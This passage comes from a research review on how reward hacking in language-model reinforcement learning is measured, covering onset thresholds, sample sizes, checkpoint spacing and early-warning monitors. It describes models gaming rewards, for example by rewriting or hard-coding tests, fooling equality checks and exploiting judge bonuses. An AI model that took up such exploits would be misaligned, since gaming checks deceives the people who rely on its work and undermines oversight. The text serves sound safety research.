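Published plots usually show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a group based at Harvard trained small models on addition, using 200 seeds at each size. The models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could solve the longer sums and one that could not.

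To check whether exact-match scoring had produced the two clusters, the researchers took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over the answers. The clusters remained, even though this measure changes smoothly if the model's probabilities do.

Their explanation for the jumps differs from both earlier ones. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after, and that a successful run scores 0.9 and a failed one 0. The average over many runs rises from 0.27 to about 0.41 and then 0.54. An experimenter who trains one model at each size could easily get 0, 0 and 0.9, and would conclude that the ability emerged at the third size. Each run really does have the ability or lack it, but the size at which the ability seems to emerge depends partly on chance.

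The real data fit this picture fairly well. The share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually with size, except between networks of two and three layers, where the two clusters appeared abruptly. This suggests a true minimum size for learning the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. On a counting task, with the same data and training settings, one seed gave a curve with a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line.

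The researchers then tested a more realistic language model. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, reset its last layer using 80 different seeds, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

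The two clusters at 10% still appeared in the loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds. The clusters differed mostly in the skill of answering in the right format, so this experiment doesn't show that deeper abilities behave the same way.

A third experiment is closer to reward hacking. Small models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. When 10% of the other training sentences favored the grammatical rule, average accuracy on sentences where the two rules gave different answers jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some individual seeds scored 0%, while others scored 80 to 100%.

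At another setting, with 90% of such sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70%, but most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%. The larger models consistently followed one rule or the other. Similarly, an honest strategy and an exploit often earn the same proxy reward, and only a separate test distinguishes them.

### A real threshold with a smooth cause

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharp changes and worked out where they should occur. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and then checked whether the models could complete these facts exactly.

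With a fixed share of biographies in the training text, accuracy stayed near zero as the models grew from 14 million parameters, then climbed quickly to above 60% once they passed a critical size. The share of biographies also had a threshold. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the training text, and 80% of them when biographies made up 40%, the next share tested. Gu and colleagues tested 70-million-parameter models at intervals of 5 percentage points and found that accuracy improved more steadily once the share was above 30%.

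More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of them. Exact completion is scored pass or fail, but Gu and colleagues report that the transitions also appear in the validation loss, which is continuous.

They explain the threshold by treating a model as a store of limited capacity that does best to spend its space where it reduces the average loss most. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let r be the share of biographies in the training text and M the model's total capacity. Suppose that spending m units of capacity on web text leaves a web loss of A·m^(−β), with A and β positive, and that each unit spent on biographies lowers the biography loss by k. Biographies are worth learning only when the first unit spent on them gains more than the last unit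 spent on web text:

r·k > (1 − r)·β·A·M^(−β−1).

If the share is too low or the model too small, the model does best by using all its capacity for web text, and it memorizes no biographies however often it sees them. Raising either r or M eventually reverses the inequality. From then on, in this simplified version, all additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has learned them. A model twice the critical size would use half its capacity for them. On a logarithmic axis, this growth looks like a sudden leap, although the amount memorized rises continuously from zero.

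The steep change here was predictable, as in Deng and colleagues' forecasts of hacking, but predicting the threshold took a theory of why it exists. The inequality implies that, when r is small, the critical share falls roughly as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues confirmed a power law of this kind on their biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. Plain extrapolation failed when they fitted the number of training steps needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above. Even an exponential fit predicted less than half the true number at 25%.

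### Whether a performance curve can settle the question

Some researchers think all of this evidence is of the wrong kind. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an argument that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. In physics, they argue, emergence means that a few large-scale variables come to predict a system's behavior without reference to its parts, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. By that standard, a jump in a benchmark score is not enough to show emergence. Researchers would have to find a simplified mechanism inside the network that explains the new behavior.

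Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think this matters especially for language models, because their training data already contain so much structure. A model might do something impressive by recombining what it has read, without any internal reorganization. They list five kinds of evidence that would help:

- a simpler description of the model that becomes available as it grows;
- a critical point in some quantity that the experimenter controls;
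- compressed internal representations that the model makes use of;
- new internal building blocks;
- generalization across very different tasks.

Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would ask whether a simple circuit inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the circuit explains the behavior without referring to individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also holds that disputes over metrics miss the nature of emergence, but he concludes that the emergence is genuine.

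This standard helps in deciding what to call emergence, but an engineer who wants a warning before a system's behavior changes cares about the curve, whether or not a physicist would call the change emergent. Knowing the mechanism could still help the engineer predict where the curve will bend, as it did for the biographies.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, repeats the original argument that accuracy and exact match jump while loss and token probabilities follow a smooth power law across model sizes. This fits the arithmetic results, but it is too general. On the exams that Du and colleagues studied, the probability of the correct option stayed flat and then began to rise, and Gu and colleagues found transitions in the loss as well. Scoring probably explains much of the sharpness in the early plots, particularly for long answers, but it does not explain all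 the thresholds.

### What carries over to reward hacking

The most useful practice to carry over from this dispute is rescoring fixed outputs. Researchers can rescore saved rollouts from a reward hacking experiment with a finer measure of the true reward. If the collapse in true reward becomes a gradual decline, the abruptness came from the original measure. The caution about overconfidence also applies, because a quantity that changes smoothly during training may be unrelated to the exploit. The new measure therefore has to distinguish hacking from honest work.

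An emerging ability rises from near zero, while the true reward usually falls from a higher starting point. If the true reward is an exact match on ten tokens, a drop in per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60. The strict score therefore magnifies the start of a decline from high accuracy, though it would hide the start of an improvement from low accuracy. The hacking rate does start near zero, so it is the closer parallel to an emerging ability, especially when an exploit takes several steps that must all succeed.

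The formula also describes a model's competence, which need not fall when true reward does. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained may well have still been able to sort lists after it began fooling the equality check instead. Its choice of answer changed, and a smooth improvement in skill doesn't imply a smooth change in that choice.

A larger difference is that reinforcement learning trains the policy on the score itself. Schaeffer and colleagues could change the metric without changing the models, because the benchmark played no part in training them. If a program earns a reward only when it passes all the tests, an honest program that passes nine out of ten earns nothing, while one that exploits a loophole earns the full reward. Training then favors the exploit. If the proxy had given partial credit, the same system might have kept improving its honest programs. In this case the thresholded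 metric did cause the sharp change, but the change in behavior is real, and rescoring the rollouts afterwards would not remove it.

The mirage argument also rests on the observation that loss falls smoothly as language models grow. There is less reason to expect the true reward to change smoothly during reinforcement learning, because training doesn't optimize it. Gao and colleagues did find smooth curves, but those curves don't plot reward against training time.

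The horizontal axis is also often training time rather than model size. All the checkpoints of a run share one seed, so the luck of the seed, which can produce a jump between model sizes, can't explain a jump between two well-measured checkpoints. Luck could still determine when a run starts to hack or whether it ever does. One can test whether hacking runs with different seeds fall into two clusters.

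Language models sometimes change quickly during training, even on continuous measures. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a change in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the same prompt. In-context learning is usually measured as a difference in loss, which was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, consistently across model sizes. This measure has no pass-or-fail cutoff, so a cutoff can't explain the change.

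A change can also show up in a specific measure but not in the overall loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, one character at a time. They report that the model's vocabulary statistics shifted abruptly from fragments to whole words at a point where the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The evidence comes from a single tiny model and concerns vocabulary rather than reward hacking. But the proxy reward is also an average over many kinds of behavior, and it can keep rising smoothly while the policy replaces honest answers with exploits.

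## How scores and onset thresholds shape a reward hacking curve

The quantity researchers plot partly determines whether a curve shows honest answers giving way to exploits, and how abrupt the change looks. Some quantities change at the same pace as the policy's behavior, but others can make a gradual change look sudden.

### Five quantities, from smooth to abrupt

The average true reward distorts least, provided that the reward for a single rollout is itself continuous. Suppose a policy hacks in a share h of its rollouts, and that honest rollouts earn a true reward of a on average and hacked ones b. The overall average is

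(1 − h)·a + h·b = a − h·(a − b).

If a and b stay fixed, the true reward falls linearly as the hacking rate rises, so it can't collapse more abruptly than hacking increases. A more abrupt collapse means that honest rollouts have also become worse, or hacked ones more damaging.

The hacking rate is nearly as safe, because a rollout often either contains an exploit or doesn't. But the rule for labeling a rollout as a hack can include cutoffs. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of the incomplete tests and less than 10% of the complete ones. If a model's programs met the first condition and went from passing 12% of the complete tests to 8%, they would all start counting as hacks at once, though they had hardly changed. This probably mattered little in their experiment, where exploits such as the always-equal object fail the complete tests outright.

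Labeling rules also differ in what they count. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts to cheat and programs that solve the problem but come with a test function too weak to catch errors, so their hacking rate can rise without any fall in true reward. In their other loophole, a model can hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. They found that many programs passing only those examples were ordinary mistakes, while clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but came to dominate. A hacking rate based on test results alone would mix the two and understate how steeply hard-coding grew.

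A pass-or-fail score on hidden tests can exaggerate a change much more. Deng and colleagues call a program correct only if it passes every hidden test, typically dozens of them. As with exact match on a long answer, a small drop in the pass rate on each test can become a large drop in the share of correct programs. Beigi and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the share of tests passed.

Beigi and colleagues used two language models as judges to grade, from 0 to 5, how well a model assessed a program's correctness, predicted whether the proxy tests would accept it, and identified the loophole. An answer counted toward their warning score only if it earned at least 4 on all three. In their diagnostic set, 40% of answers were high on the first two and 23% on all three. Raising an answer's last weak grade from 3 to 4 takes it from not counting to counting fully, so the warning score can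 rise faster than the understanding it measures.

Giving a whole policy one label is the most extreme case, because it reduces all of the policy's rollouts to a single score. Pan and colleagues' labels, "acceptable" and "problematic", can identify bad policies but can't show how abruptly they became bad.

### Exploits that take several steps

The measured hacking rate can rise sharply even when every rollout is labeled correctly. Suppose an exploit takes four actions in a row, such as finding the test file, opening it, changing the expected answers and saving it without breaking anything. If a policy that tries the exploit gets each action right with probability s, independently, it succeeds with probability s⁴. At s = 0.3 it succeeds in 0.8% of rollouts, at 0.5 in 6%, at 0.7 in 24% and at 0.9 in 66%. If s rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, more than half of the increase in successful hacking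 comes in the last third of that range.

The arithmetic is the same as for hidden tests, but here the all-or-nothing rule is part of the environment, since a half-finished edit to the test file earns no reward. Successful hacks therefore really do become common quickly. In a benchmark, the rule comes from the researcher, who chooses to give no credit for nine correct digits out of ten.

The log-odds scale shows how much steeper the curve becomes. If the log-odds of getting each of k actions right rise by r at every training step, the log-odds of the whole exploit rise by

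k·r·(1 − s)/(1 − sᵏ).

If an exploit needs k independent, equally likely actions, and the log-odds of each action rise at rate r, the log-odds of the full exploit rise at close to k·r while each action is rare. A four-action exploit therefore grows about four times as fast as the skill behind it. The rate falls to r once the actions are nearly reliable. A researcher who tracked only completed exploits could mistake this steady learning for a sudden discovery. Counting partial attempts, as Deng and colleagues do for one kind of failed hack, gives an earlier and gentler curve.

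### Four thresholds and one run

To compare runs, researchers usually reduce each curve to an onset step, but the thresholds they use to define onset vary by a factor of 25. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 2% of rollouts. Deng and colleagues set it at 50% because they want to know when hacking becomes dominant. Beigi and colleagues require a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row.

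Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define onset by a rise in the hacking rate instead of a fixed level. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a language model judging the answers, and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening brace. They sampled 200 answers every 10 steps. The onset for each kind is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which its rate is at least 5 percentage points above its rate at step 0. They chose a rise so that errors the judge was already making before training would not count as hacking.

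Consider an invented run in which the hacking rate starts at 0.01% and its log-odds rise by 0.1 at every step. After t steps,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −9.21 + 0.1t.

The run contains no switch and grows at a constant rate on this scale, but its onset falls at very different points under the four definitions.

| Onset definition | Used by | Approximate onset in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of episodes | MacDiarmid and colleagues | step 53 |
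| 5 points above the starting rate, twice in a row | Lyu and colleagues | step 63 |
| At least 25%, twice in a row | Beigi and colleagues | step 81 |
| At least 50% | Deng and colleagues | step 92 |

These figures apply when the rate is measured at every step. If it were measured every 10 steps, as Lyu and colleagues do, their rule would put the onset at step 70, because the rate is 3.9% at step 60 and 9.9% at step 70.

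The definition of onset also determines how useful a warning sign looks. A monitor that raised an alarm at step 70 would be 22 steps early by Deng and colleagues' threshold and 17 steps late by MacDiarmid and colleagues'. Beigi and colleagues report a lead of about 40 steps, measured from when the warning score crosses 0.35 to when the hacking rate crosses 0.25. They say the warning still comes first at nearby thresholds, but the length of the lead would change.

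Changing the threshold can reverse which of two runs looks safer. Suppose a second invented run starts at 1% and its log-odds rise by only 0.04 a step. It passes 2% at about step 18, well before the first run, but doesn't reach 50% until about step 115, well after it. The second run therefore looks riskier than the first with a 2% threshold and safer with a 50% threshold. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues found that some policies with more hacking at the start took longer to reach onset.

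A single onset step doesn't measure how sharp a transition is. The invented run has the same 50% onset as a run that jumped from 0% to 100% at step 92. Reporting the 2% onset as well lets readers calculate the speed of the transition if the log-odds rise steadily, because the distance between the two onsets is then 3.89 divided by the rise per step. In the invented run, that distance is 39 steps.

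Each rule also has its own quirks. Deng and colleagues set the onset of a run that never reaches 50% to its last step, which makes it look the same as a run that reached 50% only at the end. Lyu and colleagues measure the rise separately for each of the 14 kinds of answer, so in principle every kind could rise by 4 points, for a total of 56 points, without any onset. In practice, one kind tended to crowd out the rest. They got nearly the same result when they repeated their main analysis with cutoffs from 2.5 to 10 points, but that analysis concerned which exploits a policy adopts, not when it adopts them. In the invented run, raising the cutoff from 2.5 to 10 points would move the onset from about step 56 to step 70.

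### Twelve thresholds at once

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use many onset thresholds because any single one is arbitrary. They train a 4-billion-parameter language model in a testing environment, CHERRL, on scores from two judges. One judge grades the quality of the answer, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it finds a particular feature unrelated to quality. The researchers therefore know exactly what the exploit is and can track it separately.

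They tried four such features: particular words, a rigid three-part format, warm or reassuring closing phrases (which they call tone), and self-praise. They tested each on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The exceptions were tone on the instruction tasks and format on the medical ones.

Wang and colleagues used two signals to identify an onset, both smoothed over five steps. The first is the average gap between the total score and the quality score, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The second is the share of answers with the feature among those with a total score of at least 0.99, with thresholds of 15, 20, 25 and 30%. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives a candidate onset, the first step where both signals meet their thresholds. The official onset is the most frequent candidate, with ties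 going to the earlier step, and the range runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

| Tasks and rewarded feature | Onset step | Range over the 12 pairs | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
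| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

The width is more informative than the onset. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means 16% of all answers earned it, and a gap of 0.12 means 24% did. The 12 pairs therefore cover hacking rates from roughly 16% to 30%. The invented run above crosses that band in about 8 steps, and CHERRL's procedure would give it an onset near step 78. The medical run with particular words took 4 steps, the shortest crossing a five-step smoothing window can resolve. The run with the three-part format took 142 steps.

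Wang and colleagues attribute the slow format run to difficulty. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the three-part format in 66% of 300 attempts, against 95 to 100% for the other three features. The size of the bonus hardly changed the speed in this run, where the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. One would also expect growth to depend on skill for a multi-step exploit like this, since several parts must all be right.

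Onset times ranged from 68 to 478. Wang and colleagues link them to how often the exploited feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. Tone was about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and its exploitation began first. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, and its exploitation began last on both sets of tasks. There was only one run for each combination, so this is suggestive at best. Exploitation of the feature most strongly associated with good answers, particular words on the instruction tasks, began third.

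A single onset step still hides some of this. In five of the six runs, the official onset is the earliest of the 12 candidates, so step 301 for the format run is where a long climb first met the onset criteria. Six detection agents, which could read the answers and total scores but not the separate bonus, also had trouble dating that climb, placing its onset anywhere from step 121 to step 437. For the medical run with particular words, their estimates ranged from 76 to 110. A sharp transition didn't guarantee agreement, since one agent put the medical self-praise onset at step 158 and the other five put it between 446 and 474.

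Wang and colleagues also checked whether people can see the exploits. Five of the paper's authors rated the same 120 answers from four runs as showing no sign of the feature, weak signs, or a dominant pattern. They did not know which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and only one answer received both the lowest and the highest rating. This is good evidence that the exploits are visible in the text and that the raters shared a standard. It does not validate the onset steps, because nobody asked the raters when the hacking began, and they were not independent of the project.

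### Gradual, sudden and intermittent

A direct count of sudden cases would help more than any one definition. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15 simulated environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, with five training algorithms. They report that hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%.

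Shihab and colleagues' classification is too vague to support strong conclusions. They describe gradual cases as developing over 200 or more episodes, sudden cases as changing within 10 to 20, and sporadic cases as intermittent. They give no formal rule and don't explain how they would classify a change lasting 100 episodes. The three categories' shares add up to 100%, so either no case fell in between or someone had to decide which category it belonged in.

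The dataset may also be too small to show how quickly reward hacking changes. Shihab and colleagues analyzed 15,247 episodes and used 10 seeds for each configuration. If they ran every algorithm in every environment, that makes 750 runs of about 20 episodes each. A 20-episode run is too short to show a change that develops over 200 episodes. The recorded episodes may be a sample from longer runs, but a sample that sparse could not distinguish a change lasting 10 episodes from one lasting 50.

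Their labels add to the uncertainty. Experts annotated 2,156 episodes. Each of the other 13,091 counted as hacking if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. One detector flags sudden changes in reward, so abrupt cases may be easier to catch than slow ones. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and treat patterns in the larger set as exploratory.

The differences between algorithms may be more reliable than the overall shares, if cases were judged the same way for every algorithm. For A3C, which explores aggressively, 34% of cases were sudden, compared with 24% overall. For SAC, which updates its policy more cautiously, 78% of cases were gradual. This pattern is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for any particular proportion of sudden transitions.

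### How the answer extractor changes a collapse

Before a math answer can be scored, a program called an answer extractor has to find it in the model's text. Answer extractors can distort a measured collapse even when no onset threshold is used.

In a small open experiment from 2026, one researcher rewarded a half-billion-parameter model only for putting its final answer between special tags. Over 100 steps, the share of answers with the correct format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall had happened by step 20, the first measurement after training began, when accuracy was 0.060.

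The extractor took the last number in the text as the answer. To see how much this choice mattered, the researcher applied three extractors to the same 500 model answers and had a larger language model judge which were correct. The larger model matched the researcher's own labels in 48 of 50 cases, and it judged 28% of the 500 answers correct. Measured accuracy was 27% with the last-number extractor and 38% with a lenient one that accepts the right number anywhere in the text. It was 9% with a strict extractor that reads only what is between the tags, because the tested model often left the tags out.

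The strict extractor would therefore have shown a much smaller collapse, about 7 points instead of 20 if the model started at about 9% and ended near 2.5%. It can also show an improvement that is mostly illusory. When the researcher used it as the training reward, strict accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of answers with the right format rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Last-number accuracy ended at 0.282, barely above the untrained model's 0.265, so the model had mainly learned to use the tags.

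The collapse under the format reward is still probably real. If the last-number extractor alone had caused it, the model would have had to keep solving problems at the old rate while ending about nine in ten of its correct solutions with some other number. Another run makes that unlikely. With a reward that combined accuracy and format, the share of tagged answers rose to 0.838 and last-number accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325, so the extractor can evidently read tagged answers. Because the experiment used one seed and a tiny model, it is better evidence of how scoring can mislead than of how often such collapses happen.

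### When the harm itself has a threshold

Thresholded scores can still be appropriate, because some harms do begin at a cutoff. In an epidemic, extra infections may do limited damage until intensive-care beds run out, after which additional patients go without treatment. A plot of days above hospital capacity would jump even if the policy that manages the epidemic got worse smoothly. The hospital needs to know about that jump, and a smooth average would hide it.

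This defense works only if the cutoff is based on the harm, not on the shape of the curve. Running out of hospital beds meets that condition. A hacking rate of 25% or 50% mostly doesn't, since the damage changes little when hacking passes either level. Those thresholds are conventions for comparing runs, though Deng and colleagues' 50% is also useful as a point at which to stop training.

Where a single exploit can do serious damage, the right threshold may be far lower than any of these. At the invented run's starting rate of 0.01%, 53 steps before the earliest onset in the table, a system that handled a million tasks a day would hack about 100 of them. But a low threshold is harder to measure, because a researcher who samples 200 rollouts at that rate will usually see no hacks.

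## What sparse checkpoints, small samples and few runs hide

Drawing more rollouts makes a rare exploit easier to catch, but researchers also have to decide how often to save checkpoints, how many runs to train and what to average over. These choices can make a gradual change look abrupt, or an abrupt one look gradual, even if the detector labels every rollout correctly.

### The smallest detectable rate

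If a policy hacks in a share p of its rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that n of them contain no hack is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a policy hacks with probability p on each rollout, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A researcher who sees no hacks in n rollouts can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the hacking rate is below about 3/n, or 1.2% for 256 rollouts. A policy that hacks 1% of the time would show no hacks in about 8% of samples of that size, and one that hacks 0.1% of the time would show none in 77% of them.

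The limit determines how much warning anyone can get. The invented run from the previous section starts at 0.01%, gains 0.1 in log-odds at every step and reaches 50% at about step 92.

| Rollouts per checkpoint | Smallest detectable rate | Step at which the run reaches it | Steps left before 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2% | 48 | 44 |
| 2,560 | 0.12% | 25 | 67 |
| 25,600 | 0.012% | 2 | 90 |

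Ten times as many rollouts give 23 more steps of warning, which is ln(10) divided by the exploit's growth rate per step. If the exploit grew twice as fast, they would give only about 12.

Small samples limit what an experiment can detect even when it logs every training step. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs at every step, about 19.3 million rollouts over 75,000 steps. That is roughly 257 rollouts per step, too few to distinguish a 1% hacking rate from zero. Pooling ten neighboring steps lowers the detection limit to about 0.12% but reduces the time resolution to ten steps.

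The 3/n rule also assumes independent rollouts. Suppose a policy hacks 1% of problems every time and never hacks the rest. If 64 rollouts on each of 50 problems, 3,200 in total, show no hacks, the rule puts the upper limit on the hack rate near 0.09%. But there is about a 60% chance that the 50 problems include none that the policy hacks. For an exploit that works only on certain problems, the number of different problems matters far more than the number of rollouts.

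### Gaps between checkpoints

With checkpoints every 50 steps, the invented run has a hacking rate of 0.01% at step 0, 1.5% at step 50 and 69% at step 100. The plot looks like one jump, although nothing special happened between the last two checkpoints. If the log-odds rise by r at each step, the climb from 10% to 90% takes

4.39/r

steps, or 44 steps here. Getting three points on the climb would require a checkpoint at least every 15 steps.

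The log-odds rose by 5 in the 50 steps between the two checkpoints, so they must have risen by at least 0.1 in some step. That fits both steady growth and 49 steps of little change followed by a jump. The 50% onset could lie anywhere from step 51 to step 100, so a researcher should report it as a range.

Sparse checkpoints can also miss a change of direction. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small language models tried and failed to rewrite the tests for roughly the first 10 steps. They then mostly solved problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. All five seeds of each model followed this pattern. Checkpoints at steps 0 and 50 would have shown only a rise in successful hacking.

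Beigi and colleagues deliberately produced a longer temporary drop in hacking. They copied a checkpoint from around step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of rollouts, and trained the copy on the true reward for 80 steps. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. When they switched back to the flawed proxy, the rate passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. Checkpoints saved only at steps 180 and 300 would probably have shown two hacking policies and missed the drop between them.

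With a fixed number of rollouts, testing more checkpoints leaves fewer rollouts for each one. A researcher with 10,000 rollouts for a 100-step run could take 100 at every step, with a detection limit of 3%, or 1,000 at every tenth step, with a limit of 0.3%. Sampling every step is better for measuring how steep a climb is, while taking larger samples every tenth step is better for noticing it early.

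Gaps between model sizes raise the same problem. Beigi and colleagues describe a "threshold-like pattern" because models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters ended training with hacking rates of 8%, 48% and 65%. The log-odds of hacking rose by about 1.1 per doubling in size between the first two models and 0.7 between the last two. A gradual trend fits these three points at least as well as a threshold does.

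### A rise measured over eight checkpoints

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tracked a model's exploit rate as it rose from well below 1%. The researchers used coding problems whose automatic checkers each had a deliberate flaw, and the problem text hinted at the flaw. They trained GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to imitate example solutions that exploited some types of flaw (a method called supervised fine-tuning), then measured how often it exploited other types.

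| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The measured rate climbed through several intermediate values. If the researchers had saved only checkpoints 15 and 100, they would have seen only a rise from 0.45% to 44%. The growth rate per step is less certain because EleutherAI gives two slightly different lists of training steps for the eight checkpoints.

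The first measurement is also imprecise because it rests on two exploits in around 10,000 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.07%, so the true rise by checkpoint 6 could be much larger or smaller than the apparent tenfold rise.

Four of the exploit types, covering 62 problems, seemed to first appear at checkpoint 25. With 64 attempts per problem, there would have been about 4,000 attempts at each earlier checkpoint. Finding no exploits in that many attempts rules out only rates above about 0.08%, and the rate measured at checkpoint 25 was 0.099%. These exploits may therefore have been present earlier at a rate too low to detect. Their later growth, to 4% at checkpoint 44 and 33% at checkpoint 76, is far too large to be explained by this detection limit.

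### Estimating rates too low to count

EleutherAI's main aim was to estimate exploit rates without waiting for exploits to become common. The method, importance sampling, makes the rare event more frequent and then corrects for having done so. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning for it, choosing openings likely to lead to an exploit, and let the model continue. For a single problem, the estimated exploit rate is

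(1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the opening used in attempt i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model under study would produce the opening with probability p(yᵢ), and the method that supplied the openings produces it with probability q(yᵢ).

Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the model and one in a hundred under the method that supplies it. Each exploit that follows then counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit. If a fifth of the rollouts with such openings end in exploits, the estimated rate is 0.002%. At that rate, ordinary counting would need 50,000 rollouts to find one exploit on average.

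The weights become tiny unless the openings are ones the model might plausibly have written itself. EleutherAI took its openings from a "donor", a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits with the reasoning left out. The donor still reasoned in the original model's style but tended toward cheating. At checkpoint 1, its five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

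The resulting estimates were poor at first. At checkpoints 1 and 15 they were about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15 they fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. From checkpoint 76 on, they exceeded 100%, an impossible rate. The formula is correct on average, but a few rare openings with very large weights can account for most of the total. If those openings turn up once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 1,000 misses them about 90% of the time and gives an estimate that is far too low. EleutherAI also found that most of the early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating, so openings designed to prompt such reasoning did not reflect how they usually arose.

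The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level for predicting which exploit types would pass a 10% rate at any point in training. For each type, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used its slope as the forecast. They scored the forecasts by the chance that a randomly chosen type that passed 10% had a higher slope than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. With Claude's openings, the scores were 0.27 and 0.52.

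This test is much easier than it sounds, because the forecast mostly had to tell a model trained to cheat from one that wasn't. Of the 16 cases, 6 passed 10%. Of the other ten, eight came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and math data, and only two were exploit types that stayed below 10% in the cheating model. EleutherAI points this out and says it chose the 10% cutoff arbitrarily and tried no others.

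The experiment also used no reinforcement learning. *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier EleutherAI post, describes trying it on Qwen 3 models, where hacking rose about five times more slowly than reward. Some of that rise came from honest but faulty programs that weak checkers accepted. The researchers moved to fine-tuning partly because its learning curves were more predictable. Fine-tuning supplies examples of cheating from the first step, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to come across an exploit before training can reward it. The smooth climb in the table may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

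### A warning that doesn't depend on rare events

Beigi and colleagues' warning score avoids the detection limit in another way. It comes from questions about a fixed set of hacked programs, so every answer provides information about the checkpoint, even if the policy itself never hacks.

Of the score's three parts, judging correctness passed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, predicting acceptance at about step 47 and identifying the loophole at about step 103. The combined score passed it near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking.

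To check whether the score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed, Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both quantities. Twenty steps later, checkpoints that had little hacking but high scores reached a hacking rate of 37%, compared with 25% for those that had low scores but were already hacking 15–30% of the time. The individual figures are rough because the grid has nine cells, with an average of about 22 checkpoints each, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

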